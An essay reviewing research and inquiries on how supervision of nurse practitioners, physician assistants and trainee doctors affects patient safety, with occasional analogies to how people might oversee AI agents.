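Nursing organisations objected to the study when it was still a working paper. *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* (Brooks, 2023) collected responses from AANP, the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners and the Emergency Nurses Association. The organisations criticised, among other things, the study's lack of peer review, small number of NPs and reliance on a single work setting.

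The paper has since passed peer review. "Single work setting" is a fair description if it means the VHA, though Brooks wrongly describes the study as covering one emergency department. AANP contrasted the 156 NPs in the study with the 355,000 then licensed in the country, but the size of the profession barely affects the precision of the estimates. The number of NPs studied does affect it, but the margins of error already account for that. Chan and Chen also repeated the analysis with 491 NPs in 110 departments and got similar results.

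A stronger objection is that VHA emergency departments may not resemble others. The patients were 62 years old on average, and nine in ten were men. The VHA's emergency NPs were also older than those elsewhere (51 on average, against 43), but any extra experience should have helped them.

The study's unadjusted data doesn't allow a fair comparison, because NPs and physicians saw different mixes of patients. *Working Paper Claims Nurse Practitioners Have Lower Productivity Than Physicians*, AANP's longer reply, nevertheless argues that this data "tells the real story". Before adjustment, the NPs' patients cost less, had fewer preventable stays and were less than half as likely to die within 30 days (0.63 percent, against 1.44 percent for physicians' patients).

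AANP also cited studies with more favourable results. One found that adding a round-the-clock NP service for trauma patients shortened their stays, but it compared the same department with and without extra staff, not NPs with physicians. Another used eight years of national survey data and found that patients who saw only an NP or PA had fewer tests, drugs and hospital stays than physicians' patients, but this could also be because they were less ill.

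Physicians' groups have overreached in the other direction. O'Reilly, in *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, presents the study alongside the American Medical Association's (AMA) work with more than 40 medical associations and societies to defeat legislation that would widen NP practice. But the study compares physicians with unsupervised NPs, all of whom had full practice authority. It has no group of supervised NPs, so it cannot show whether supervision would have helped. When Smith interviewed Chan for the AMA in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Chan listed the effect of supervision among the things that researchers still need to study, and called a clinician's title a "coarse signal" of productivity.

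### Primary care under oversight

The most serious evidence on the other side comes from the same health system. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) studies how well individual clinicians in VHA primary care keep their patients out of hospital. The 2022 manuscript follows 802,777 male veterans who joined 725 clinics between 2005 and early 2017. Software assigned each new patient to the clinician with the most unused capacity, so within a clinic the assignment depended mainly on who had room at the time, much as assignment in the emergency department depended on the roster.

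Currie and Zhang rated 7,548 clinicians on how many of their patients went to hospital over three years for mental health problems, for heart and circulatory problems, and for conditions that good primary care can usually manage. Physicians did about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than NPs and PAs. A standard deviation was 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the measure, so the gap was only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over three years. They caution that the VHA may have picked unusually good NPs to run primary care teams. Still, the result, like the null results of the randomised trials, does not support the idea that NPs and PAs do worse in primary care.

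The two studies differ in supervision as well as setting, so their results may not mean that NPs are fine in primary care and less good in emergencies. Chan and Chen point out that NPs and PAs in the primary care study mostly had to work under a physician's supervision or oversight, because nearly all of the study period predates the 2016 change. Currie and Zhang describe the same clinicians as having full authority to diagnose and prescribe. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a clinician may write prescriptions alone while a physician remains answerable for the work and reviews some of it later.

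Separating the effect of setting from that of supervision would require comparing supervised and unsupervised NPs in both primary care and emergency departments. These studies provide only one group from each setting, and the groups also differ in supervision, so supervision could explain all of the difference between them or none of it. A primary care clinician also keeps a patient for nearly two years on average and can correct a mistake at the next visit, whereas an emergency clinician usually sees the patient once.

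Currie and Zhang also found that the better clinicians ordered fewer tests and made fewer referrals, but this does not mean that the others should have copied them. They warn administrators against simply cutting "unnecessary" tests, because a weaker clinician may need them to get the same result. A similar caution applies to an AI agent that asks its supervisor too many questions, because forbidding the questions will make the agent look more efficient without making it more competent.

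The other finding is that, in clinics with a mental health specialist on hand, clinicians who used the specialist more for same-day joint consultations did better on all three measures, including heart problems. The consultations may not be the cause, since good clinicians may be more inclined to ask for help. But the finding suggests that asking for help is not in itself a sign of low skill.

### Changes in the law

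Other researchers have used changes in state law, usually by comparing how health changed in states that let NPs practise more freely with how it changed over the same years in states that did not change their rules. Chan and Chen describe the findings as mixed. Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova (2018) found that people used more health care after NPs gained independence, and found some evidence that its quality improved. Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell (2019) studied laws that let NPs prescribe independently and found better access to mental health care and better mental health. Another study found that a greater supply of NPs had little effect on access or prices.

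These studies measure outcomes for a whole population, including people who previously had no clinician, so the results can be good even if each NP gives worse care than a physician. Suppose that in a year 10 percent of people with no clinician are hospitalized, compared with 6 percent of NPs' patients and 5 percent of physicians' patients. Suppose also that in a town of 1,000 people, physicians look after 800 and the other 200 have no clinician.

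- Before the law changes, 40 of the physicians' patients and 20 of the people without care go to hospital, or 60 in all.
- Afterwards, physicians treat 700 people, NPs treat 250 and only 50 go without. The hospital stays are then 35, 15 and 5, or 55 in all.

The town is better off overall, even though 100 people moved from a physician to a slightly worse clinician. A legislator needs to know this total effect to decide whether to change the law. The state studies don't provide the comparison between clinicians that a hospital needs to decide who should see the next patient.

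Anaesthesia provides a more direct test of dropping supervision. Under Medicare rules, a physician must supervise nurse anaesthetists for the hospital to be paid. In 2001 the US government let states opt out of this requirement, and 14 had done so by 2005. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians* (Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell, 2010) used Medicare data from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that opting out increased deaths or complications in hospital.

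This is decent evidence that the rule change did no great harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of supervision itself, because the opt-out allowed hospitals to stop supervising without requiring them to. If only one operation in ten lost its supervision, a 20 percent rise in deaths among those operations would raise the overall death rate by 2 percent, which would be very hard to detect. The opt-out also provides no evidence about how many nurses one anaesthetist can safely oversee.

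### How much a title predicts

Chan and Chen count the NP as better than the physician in 38 percent of random pairs, but "better" here means only a lower total cost per case. That total is the cost of the emergency visit plus $19,220 for every admission or preventable hospital stay. It does not include deaths, so a clinician who sent home a patient with a fatal condition could still have a low total cost.

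The arithmetic behind the figure shows why a title predicts so little. On a logarithmic scale, the average NP's cases cost 0.067 more than the average physician's, or about 7 percent. The variance between individuals was 0.048 among NPs and 0.045 among physicians. The difference between a random NP and a random physician therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.048 + 0.045), or about 0.305. If costs followed bell curves, the chance that the NP is cheaper would be

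Φ(−0.067 / 0.305) = Φ(−0.22) ≈ 41 percent,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Chan and Chen estimated the actual shape of the curves and got 38 percent. Even if the true average gap were twice as large, their figure would be 28 percent. For the NP to be cheaper in only 5 percent of pairs, by the bell-curve calculation, the average gap would have to be more than seven times its actual size.

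Within each profession, age and gender did not predict who performed well, and neither did a doctoral degree among NPs. In a random pair of one physician and one NP, the physician performed better only 62 percent of the time, but had the riskier patients about 75 percent of the time and the higher pay about 99 percent of the time.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a professional title is its model name or a label such as "frontier" or "clinical grade". If such labels work like professional titles, they may correctly describe the average agent but still be a poor basis for deciding what a particular agent may do alone. A record of that agent's own work on randomly assigned cases is a much better basis.

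Unlike two NPs with the same licence, two copies of one model with the same instructions and tools should perform about equally well, so one copy's record also applies to the rest. But a developer can change the model, or an operator its instructions, without changing the agent's name. A supervisor who still relies on the old record is then in effect trusting a new worker.

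## Studies that vary how closely clinicians are supervised

To find out whether a supervisor would have prevented the extra hospital stays in Chan and Chen's study, researchers would have to compare more supervision with less, for similar clinicians and patients. Few studies do this, and the best of them studied doctors in training, whom hospitals have to supervise anyway.

"Direct supervision" can mean that the supervisor is present or that they approve decisions in advance, and "indirect supervision" can mean that they are available by phone or that they review the work later. Evidence about one of these arrangements is weak evidence about the others.

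### PAs and undiagnosed patients

In July 2025 Nicola Cooper and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a rapid review in The BMJ of 40 studies that compared PAs with doctors in high-income countries. According to BMJ Group, the reviewers concluded that PAs provide safe and effective care when doctors supervise them directly and the patients already have a diagnosis, or when PAs perform procedures they are highly trained in. The reviewers found too little evidence to support PAs assessing undiagnosed patients under indirect supervision, and warned that this practice "may risk patient safety".

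The studies behind these conclusions are weak. Most were American analyses of routine records, and some of these analyses did not account for differences between the PAs' patients and the doctors'. Only four studies came from the UK, where a dispute about PAs had prompted the review. The warning is therefore based more on a lack of evidence than on evidence of harm.

In practice, the kind of supervision and the kind of patient tend to vary together. A PA on a surgical ward looks after patients whose problem is known, with surgeons close by, whereas a PA in general practice sees whoever walks in while the supervising doctor is busy with other patients. *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK* (Greenhalgh and McKee, 2025) reports that PAs seemed to struggle in primary care, where supervision was harder to arrange. But PAs there also had more autonomy, more varied patients, more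 uncertain decisions and less institutional support, so it's hard to say how much of the trouble came from supervision.

To separate them, researchers could take PAs who see undiagnosed patients and require a random half to consult a doctor before each patient leaves. Nobody seems to have run that trial. Bigge (2026) screened 1,508 records on PAs for *From Delegation to Measurable Safety*, and found good results in selected, supervised and often protocol-driven work, but no proof that PAs match doctors across undiagnosed patients. Cooper's warning still seems sensible, because Chan and Chen found more preventable hospital stays in this situation.

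### Senior doctors on ward rounds

Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a nine-month randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital in which 22 attending physicians switched between two ways of supervising residents. Attending physicians are the senior doctors responsible for a ward's patients. Under standard supervision, the attending met each newly admitted patient, then only heard about them in a meeting room. Under increased supervision, the attending also joined the residents' daily rounds on patients admitted earlier.

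Trained nurses then searched the patients' charts for medical errors. They found 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under increased supervision. That is 15 percent fewer, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Finn and colleagues concluded that more supervision may not make patients safer.

This conclusion is too strong for the data. Jason Frank points out in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 187*, a review of the trial for medical educators, that it was only large enough to detect a 40 percent difference. The p-value implies that the results are compatible with anything from about 35 percent fewer errors to 10 percent more. Most hospitals would welcome 15 percent fewer errors, if the reduction were real. Preventable harm to patients was also somewhat lower with increased supervision (70.9 events per 1,000 patient-days, against 80), but chance could explain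 that difference too.

Attendings met the new patients under both arrangements, so the trial tested their extra presence after a senior doctor had already had a chance to correct the diagnosis. It has little bearing on what happens when no senior doctor sees the patient.

The effects on the residents were clearer. Interns, who are in their first year, spoke for 55 minutes during rounds with an attending and 64 minutes without one. When an attending was present, the share of interns who felt efficient fell from 73 to 55 percent, and the share of more senior residents who felt autonomous fell from 97 to 58 percent. The loss of autonomy mainly harms training, but interns speaking less could also affect safety, because an intern who has noticed something odd about a patient may be less likely to mention it in front of an attending. The attendings rated the quality of care higher when they joined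 the rounds, so a supervisor's impression of having helped is probably not a good measure of whether supervision works.

### Intensive care at night

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) compared on-site supervision of residents at night with supervision available by phone. The trial ran for a year in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) spent the nights in the unit with the residents. In the other weeks, the residents could phone the daytime intensivists or the fellows (doctors training in the specialty).

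Of the patients admitted on nights with an intensivist on site, 19 percent died in the unit, compared with 18 percent of those admitted on the other nights. The risk ratio was 1.07 (0.90 to 1.28). Stays were about equally long. The researchers found no significant benefit even in the groups where they most expected one: the sickest patients, those who arrived at night, and those admitted in the months when the residents were least experienced.

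Having a specialist available by phone therefore seems to have worked about as well as having one in the building, but the residents did not have to decide when to call, because the unit expected them to discuss every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour. That rule is a trigger, like the clinic's oxygen rule. On a typical night without an intensivist on site, the intensivists at home took two calls and the fellows took another two. The patients also had a full team led by an intensivist all day.

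In the VHA emergency departments, by contrast, a physician was always nearby but the NPs had no duty to consult one, and their patients did no better when the physician was a good one. Together, the two studies suggest that a duty to consult may matter more than how far away the supervisor is. This is speculative, because the settings differ in many other ways and neither study varied that duty.

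The trial's finding of "no effect" is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes a 10 percent reduction in deaths, which would mean about 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients as sick as those in this unit.

### Whether more supervision is always safer

Both trials added supervision where there was already a lot of it. Kerlin and colleagues describe an observational study by Wallace and colleagues (2012) of 49 American intensive care units, some of which had much less supervision. Among the 22 units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day, those with an intensivist at night had lower death rates, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In the 27 units where intensivists were always involved during the day, having one at night made no difference to death rates.

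Diminishing returns from supervision would explain this result. An expert who sees a patient once can catch a wrong diagnosis, and a second look the same night will usually confirm the first. But units that choose to employ night intensivists may differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the returns diminish.

Extra supervision might also do harm. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that bringing in a different doctor at night may have disrupted continuity of care for some patients, which could have cancelled out a benefit to others. They also worry that rich hospitals will hire night intensivists away from hospitals that have too few.

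So the claim that more supervision is always safer is unproven, and the trials were too small to refute it. For a health system with few supervisors, the better question is where they would help most. A night shift by an intensivist may do some good in a well-staffed unit, but it would probably do more in a unit that has no intensivist during the day. The same reasoning applies to a person overseeing AI agents, because time spent rechecking work leaves less time for work that nobody has checked.

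### Prior approval and later review

There is very little evidence about prior approval on its own. The closest evidence comes from anaesthesia, where the supervisor takes part at set moments. An American anaesthetist (a physician) often directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or resident in each room throughout. To bill Medicare for this, the anaesthetist must personally take part in the most demanding steps, such as putting the patient to sleep and waking them.

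Outcomes under this arrangement seem similar to those of anaesthetists working alone. *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time*, an analysis of 15,084 operations, found no significant differences in deaths or in heart, lung or kidney complications between supervised residents, supervised nurse anaesthetists or assistants, and solo anaesthetists. But *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, from another hospital, reports markedly more drug errors when supervised residents or interns gave the anaesthetic than when attending anaesthetists did. These findings are compatible because drug errors occurred in only about 0.1 percent of cases and caused no permanent harm, so they would barely change the rate of complications. The errors do suggest that a supervisor who attends the critical steps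 cannot prevent every mistake between them.

Prior approval has a different weakness, which is that a supervisor who doesn't see the patient can judge only what the clinician reports. If the PA never asks the woman with the cough about her weight, the physician will hear about a straightforward pneumonia and approve the antibiotic, whereas a physician in the room might have noticed that her clothes were loose. Approval should therefore be good at catching bad decisions based on good information, such as a wrong dose, but much worse at catching missing information. The same problem arises when an AI agent writes its own summary for the supervisor, and a supervisor who approves such summaries all day may start to accept them without enough checking (automation bias).

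Many supervisors review charts later and co-sign them, but hardly anyone seems to have measured whether co-signing finds errors. Finn's trial shows that charts contain evidence of errors. The rates above imply that the nurses found roughly 570. But they had training, a standard method and no other work at the time, unlike a physician signing a pile of charts at the end of the week.

Reviewers catch even fewer errors when they read only a sample of cases. Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 cases a week and makes a serious error in 1 percent of them. A reviewer who reads a random 5 percent of the cases reads 50 a week and comes across one serious error every two weeks on average. If the reviewer recognises half of these errors, they find about one of the 40 serious errors the agent makes every four weeks.

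Review of this kind is more useful for learning, and an agent has an advantage over a clinician in this respect. If a reviewer finds a mistake that an agent makes repeatedly, the operator may be able to correct every copy of the agent at once, whereas a physician who finds a mistake in a PA's chart may improve the work of one PA.

### The supervisor's load

A supervisor who is formally present may still be busy elsewhere. In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Michael Burns and colleagues studied 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery in 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They calculated the average number of operations each patient's anaesthetist was covering at once during that patient's surgery. They matched patients on health, operation and hospital, and counted how many died within 30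 days or had one of six kinds of major complication.

| Operations covered at once | Patients | Death or major complication | Extra cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.9 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 6.9 |

The relative increases are 4 percent and 14 percent, and neither is likely to be due to chance. The measure combines deaths with complications, so these figures do not show how much of the increase was in deaths.

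The main worry is confounding. Adjustment may not remove it, since Chan and Chen's ordinary comparison had the wrong sign even after very detailed adjustment. The bias could go either way. An anaesthetist quoted in University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* says that anaesthetists should cover four rooms only in situations that seem safe. If hospitals follow that advice, the patients in the last row had lower risks to begin with, and the true effect of load is larger than it looks. But surgeons and recovery nurses may also be stretched on days when anaesthetists cover four rooms, and that may cause some of the extra complications.

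The evidence that covering three to four operations is riskier than covering one to two is fairly good, but the 4 percent increase in the middle group may not be real, because hidden confounding could easily explain it. If an unrecorded factor doubled a patient's risk and affected 10 percent of patients in the comparison group, it would have to affect about 14 percent of the middle group to produce that whole increase, which is easy to believe. To produce the 14 percent increase in the last group, it would have to affect about 25 percent of those patients, which is harder to believe after careful matching.

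Evidence on long hours, another kind of load, is mixed. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) summarises a study of operations that began after the anaesthetist had worked for at least 16 hours without a break. The main combined outcome did not differ significantly, but more patients died in hospital.

### When several cases need the supervisor at once

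Supervising several rooms could cause harm if two patients need the same anaesthetist at the same moment. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) measured how often this would happen, using a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. The study counted, minute by minute, how many patients were at a critical point, such as going to sleep, waking up or having dangerously low oxygen. It then calculated on how many days there would have been too few anaesthetists for at least five minutes.

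With two rooms per anaesthetist, there would have been such a lapse on 35 percent of days, and with three rooms, on 99 percent. A lapse often just means that a patient waits a while to be put to sleep, so these are not rates of harm. Some of the researchers' colleagues also thought that experienced nurse anaesthetists did not need an anaesthetist beside them for straightforward cases.

The lapses happened mostly because nearly all the rooms started their first operation at about the same time, and each first case needed the anaesthetist for about 22 minutes. When Epstein and Dexter left out the critical moments before 8 a.m., as if the hospital had staggered its starts or brought in extra anaesthetists early, the share of days with a lapse fell from 35 percent to zero with two rooms per anaesthetist, and from 99 to 14 percent with three. The 14 percent rose to 62 percent if someone also had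 to cover staff breaks.

### How many agents one person can oversee

None of these ratios carries over directly to AI agents. An anaesthetist can cover three rooms because each has a trained clinician who watches the patient continuously and knows when to call for help. An agent may not know when to call, and then having a supervisor available is of little use.

Even if an agent always calls when it should, there is a limit, and it is lower than an average would suggest. Let each of *n* agents need its supervisor for a share *q* of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two need the supervisor at a given moment is

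1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second term is the chance that no agent needs help, and the third is the chance that exactly one does.

| Agents per supervisor | Two or more need help, if each needs it 5% of the time | If each needs it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 5 | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 26% | 61% |

If ten agents each need help 5 percent of the time, they would keep a supervisor busy for half the day on average, but at least two of them would need help at once 9 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because an agent that has to wait still needs help afterwards, when another agent may need it too.

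Agents are also likely to need help at the same times. If an operator runs ten copies of one model and their shared database goes down, all ten may call within a minute, much like the operating rooms at half past seven. A fixed ratio, such as the legal caps on how many PAs a physician may supervise, does not account for such clusters. Staggering the work and sharing supervisors both help. Epstein and Dexter cite a French simulation by Paoletti and Marty in which adding one unassigned "floater" anaesthetist greatly reduced the risk of a lapse, and larger groups of operating rooms had fewer lapses. Sharing works only if any supervisor can take over any case, and Epstein and Dexter caution that a substitute may do worse with a complex patient whose care someone else has planned.

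Agents are in one respect easier to oversee than operating rooms, because an agent preparing a refund or an appointment letter can usually wait for its supervisor, while a patient whose oxygen is falling cannot. If such an agent stops before any step that is hard to undo, a busy supervisor delays the work instead of missing a step that needed review. The risk is then that a supervisor with a long queue rushes the approvals.

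An operator could directly measure how many agents one supervisor can oversee. Piquette, Mylopoulos and LeBlanc (2012), in *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, randomly assigned 54 intensive care residents to handle a simulated emergency with a supervisor who was distant, immediately available or in the room. The same design would be easier to run with agents, since one agent can work through identical cases under every arrangement. The operator could plant known errors among the cases and add agents until the supervisor starts to miss the errors.

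## Inquiries and case reports of supervision that failed

The studies so far count deaths, errors and hospital stays but rarely record how supervision broke down for a particular patient, as coroners and inspectors do. In England, the deaths of several patients treated by PAs contributed to a bitter dispute about the profession. In November 2024 the government commissioned Professor Gillian Leng to review the safety of PAs and of anaesthesia associates, who do a similar job in operating theatres.

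### The Leng review's evidence

*The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) assessed 608 pieces of evidence and kept 24 as core research on safety and effectiveness. Leng's team also surveyed 8,558 frontline staff, met families of patients who had died and commissioned focus groups with 31 patients and members of the public. They asked every hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS) for five years of data on "never events", serious mistakes that proper precautions should always prevent. The health inspectorate counted mentions of PAs in coroners' reports.

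None of the research was randomised. Leng found only two published studies on the safety of PAs in primary care, both from before the pandemic. One rated PAs' consultation records as appropriate more often than GPs' records, but the other rated PAs' consultations as lower in quality. She concluded that there was no compelling evidence that PAs were either safe or unsafe in primary care. The hospital studies were small and inconclusive, and nobody had published any research on the safety of anaesthesia associates.

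Greenhalgh and McKee's review of UK research found that PAs seemed to struggle in primary care, but no study in the review examined safety incidents or the safety of prescribing. Only one had a doctor judge PAs' competence by watching them work, and it covered four PAs. Because studies that don't look for incidents won't find any, Greenhalgh and McKee are right to warn against treating the absence of reported incidents as evidence of safety.

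Because there was so little research, Leng relied heavily on what clinicians and patients told her. Among doctors who had recently worked with PAs, only 29 percent in primary care and 14 percent in hospitals thought that PAs should diagnose illness. PAs were much more likely to think such tasks appropriate. They all gave these opinions during a dispute that people regularly described as "toxic", and staff with strong views were probably more likely to reply. But doctors also told Leng that they regularly caught PAs' mistakes before they caused harm. If so, the results of studies of PAs, like those of the nurse trials, partly reflect their supervisors' work.

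### Recommendations and objections

Leng found no convincing reason to abolish either role, but also no case for leaving them unchanged. Her 18 recommendations included a new title, "physician assistant", and a rule that PAs should not see undifferentiated patients except within clearly defined national protocols. She also recommended that new PAs spend at least two years in hospitals before moving to primary care, that a named doctor take overall responsibility for each PA, and that doctors get training and extra time for supervising.

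In a press release, the British Medical Association (BMA, 2026), the doctors' union, called the review's recommendations "limited" and urged the government to prohibit PAs from seeing undifferentiated patients. AAPA, the American PAs' association, complained that the review went further than its evidence supported.

AAPA is right that the research did not show that PAs were harming undiagnosed patients. Still, a health system need not wait for proof of harm before giving the hardest cases to its best-trained staff. Cooper and colleagues' review of PAs supports this caution, because it found too little evidence to support this kind of work. The bigger gap is in the evidence on the benefits of PAs. Leng found no study of whether PAs made it easier to get an appointment, although that was a main reason for hiring them. She could not tell whether a PA's patients did as well as if they had seen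 "somebody, or indeed nobody, else". The rule may not make patients safer if it leaves them waiting a fortnight for a GP.

### From instructions to guidance

Ministers accepted every recommendation on 16 July 2025, the day the review came out. NHS England's *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025), issued the same day, asked employers to take "immediate actions". Employers were to use the new titles and require new PAs to work in a hospital for two years before entering primary care. PAs in any setting were not to triage patients (sort them by urgency) or see undifferentiated patients. The response left out Leng's exception for patients covered by a protocol.

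The instructions lasted a month. On 11 August the PAs' union, United Medical Associate Professionals (UMAPs), asked the High Court to review the decision to accept the recommendations. A judge refused to suspend them on 15 August, according to *Jonathan Auburn KC and Oliver Jackson in legal challenge over Physician Associates*, published by 11KBW, the chambers of two barristers in the case. But that day NHS England reissued its letter without the list of immediate actions. In answers to common questions, NHS England (2025) now described the original letter as guidance and said that PAs could see adults already triaged as having minor ailments, within protocols agreed by the medical colleges. Pulse's *NHSE FAQ waters down physician associate review actions for GP practices* (2025) reported that GPs' leaders warned this could "muddy the water".

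The exception makes sense, but it depends on the person doing triage to recognise a minor ailment. In the emergency departments Chan and Chen studied, the patients who did worse with NPs seem to have been the ones who looked simple.

NHS England promised that an expert group would write the national protocols, with existing guidance from the GPs' college as a stopgap. In November 2025 the health minister Karin Smyth, in a written answer headed *Physician Assistants*, said that NHS England was still considering its next steps. The Royal College of Physicians has since asked its members to comment on a draft protocol. In July 2026 the BMA complained that many of the recommendations were still not in force. The number of PAs employed in general practice through the main funding scheme fell by 9 percent, from 1,099 full-time posts in July 2025 to 997 in February 2026, according to Pulse's *Government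 launches consultation into physician associate name change* (2026).

UMAPs lost again in July 2026, when Mr Justice MacDonald refused to let the case proceed on any ground, as recorded in the High Court's *Notification of the Judge's decision on the application for permission* (2026). One ground was that the recommendations rested on too little evidence. He replied that a court would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information, and that Leng had acknowledged the gaps in the evidence. His ruling means that ministers could lawfully act on weak evidence. He did not find that the recommendations were correct. UMAPs asked for a hearing in person, and in September Mr Justice Sheldon heard its arguments and reserved judgment, according to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026).

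Another group of claimants wanted tighter rules. Anaesthetists United, a campaign group, and the parents of Emily Chesterton, a patient who died after seeing a PA, sued the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates both doctors and PAs, and lost in September 2025. According to Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs* (2025), the judge found it rational for the GMC to set no hard limits on what PAs may do, because such limits could stop PAs from doing work they are competent to do. That is a real drawback, but without fixed limits, somebody has to know what each PA is competent to do, and the deaths suggest that hospitals and practices often didn't know.

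### Emily Chesterton and the unread prescription

Chesterton died in 2022 of a blood clot in the lung. Such clots often cause breathlessness or a painful calf, but so do many harmless conditions. The same PA had seen her twice at her general practice. The coroner found that she would probably have survived if the PA had referred her immediately to a hospital emergency unit.

Bindmans' *Annex 2*, a court filing in the case against the GMC, quotes the coroner's findings and the family's evidence. It is one-sided, written to show that PAs are dangerous, and its details about supervision come from the family. The family says three people could have escalated the patient's case.

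- The PA had Chesterton in the room twice and could have examined her, questioned her and called a GP. The PA did not make the proper checks or recognise the warning signs, and so presumably saw no reason to call anyone.
- A GP had to sign the prescription, because PAs in the UK cannot prescribe. The GP had hundreds of prescriptions to sign that day, and this one, which the filing calls dangerous, "slipped through the net". No doctor supervised the appointments or reviewed the PA's decisions.
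- Chesterton knew that she was still ill, but she believed that she had already seen a GP. Her family would have insisted on a second opinion if they had known otherwise.

The practice therefore had a system of prior approval, and a doctor used it. But signing 300 prescriptions at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours, and 30 seconds is barely enough time to check the drug and dose, and far too little to judge whether the PA's diagnosis is right. Signing made the GP answerable for a decision in which the GP had played almost no part.

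Supervision failed differently in the other deaths that the filing describes. The PA who treated Pamela Marking did not understand the relevance of her serious symptoms. The coroner found that this PA was "effectively acting independently in the diagnosis, treatment, management and discharge", with no doctor overseeing the work. The hospital had, without evidence, treated the PA as equivalent to a grade of resident doctor.

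In Susan Pollitt's case, the hospital had certified that the PA could insert a drain to remove fluid from the abdomen, although the PA did not know basic safety rules for such drains. The coroner was concerned that certification might cover the technical part of a task and leave out the care around it. An operator could easily make this mistake with an AI agent by testing whether it can issue refunds correctly but not whether it notices fraudulent requests.

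Nominal supervision probably extends beyond these cases. The filing cites a 2024 survey by the GPs' college in which 25 to 30 percent of GPs said their practice scheduled no time for regular supervision. Unhappy GPs may have been more likely to answer, but even if the true figure were half as high, many PAs would have been supervised only when someone happened to be free.

### Unclear titles

Like Chesterton's family, Pollitt's family mistook a PA for a doctor, and they learned of the mistake only through an investigation. Bereaved relatives told Leng that this confusion had contributed to the deaths, because they would have sought more help had they known that no doctor had been consulted.

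The British title was "physician assistant" until 2014, when the government changed it to "physician associate". The GMC then added to the confusion by calling both doctors and associates "medical professionals". 1COR Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Collective nouns and confusion in the Court of Appeal* (2026) describes the BMA's failed attempt to stop this. In spring 2026 the government consulted on making "physician assistant" the legally protected title. UMAPs objected that "assistant" implies subordination and that ministers had offered no evidence for the change.

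A clearer title should help a little, but many patients won't know what a physician assistant is either. Judging by the relatives' complaint, it would have helped them more to know whether a doctor had looked at the case. Similarly, when an AI agent sends a customer a decision, telling them that no person has reviewed it and giving them a number to call is more useful than labelling the letter as written by an AI. The customer may be the only one who knows that the agent has missed something, but they can't make up for a missing review if they assume it took place.

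### Loma Linda

In California, inspectors found almost the reverse of the Chesterton case. The formal checks had lapsed, but supervisors seem to have been paying attention. The Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General's *Review of Responsiveness to Patient Care Concerns, and Credentialing and Supervision* (2026) concerns one NP and one PA who treated cancer and blood disorders at the VA system in Loma Linda. Someone complained about their care of nine patients. In four of the cases, inspectors found grounds for concern, such as poor documentation and delays in ordering drugs, scans and laboratory tests. The report does not describe harm to any patient.

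The NP did not need a physician's approval, since NPs in the VA system practise independently. The main formal safeguards were an evaluation of the NP's work after appointment and another after the NP gained permission to perform any new procedure. The NP started in December 2023 and gained permission to take bone marrow samples in August 2024. Managers completed neither evaluation until July 2025, after the inspectors had visited. The former head of the service blamed poor training and the lack of a reliable tracking system. The acting head did not know until January 2025 that a new procedure required an evaluation.

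The PA, by contrast, had to have a named physician to consult and a named alternate. The physician listed on the PA's paperwork had left the post in March 2025, and the paperwork listed no alternate. Managers did not list a current physician until July or alternates until October.

Both clinicians could escalate cases to their section head, a physician. The NP mostly saw patients in remission, and the section head said the two met almost daily. But the NP said these regular meetings began in March 2025, 15 months after the NP started. The PA discussed difficult patients with physicians but had no scheduled supervision, so the physicians mainly saw the cases the PA recognised as difficult.

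The hospital's chief of staff could also have acted sooner. The chief learned of the four patients in February 2025 and decided that other clinicians should review their care. The rules allow three working days to sign the form that starts such a review, but the chief took about five months for two of the patients, citing competing priorities.

Inspectors judged the actual supervision adequate, though they relied largely on interviews with the people involved. A closer review of two of the cases and the late evaluations of the NP found no clinical concerns. The hospital seems to have been lucky with its NP, because the formal evaluation would have taken 11 months to reveal that an NP was bad at taking bone marrow samples.

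An AI agent's paperwork can go out of date in the same way. For example, its escalation address may belong to someone who has left. The operator can test for this by occasionally sending a made-up urgent case through the agent and checking who responds and how fast.

### What cases can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail in a particular way. Chesterton's death, for example, showed that a doctor's signature does not guarantee that the doctor has thought about the patient. But the cases provide almost no evidence of how often such failures happen, because inquiries start from a death or a complaint and do not cover the consultations that went well.

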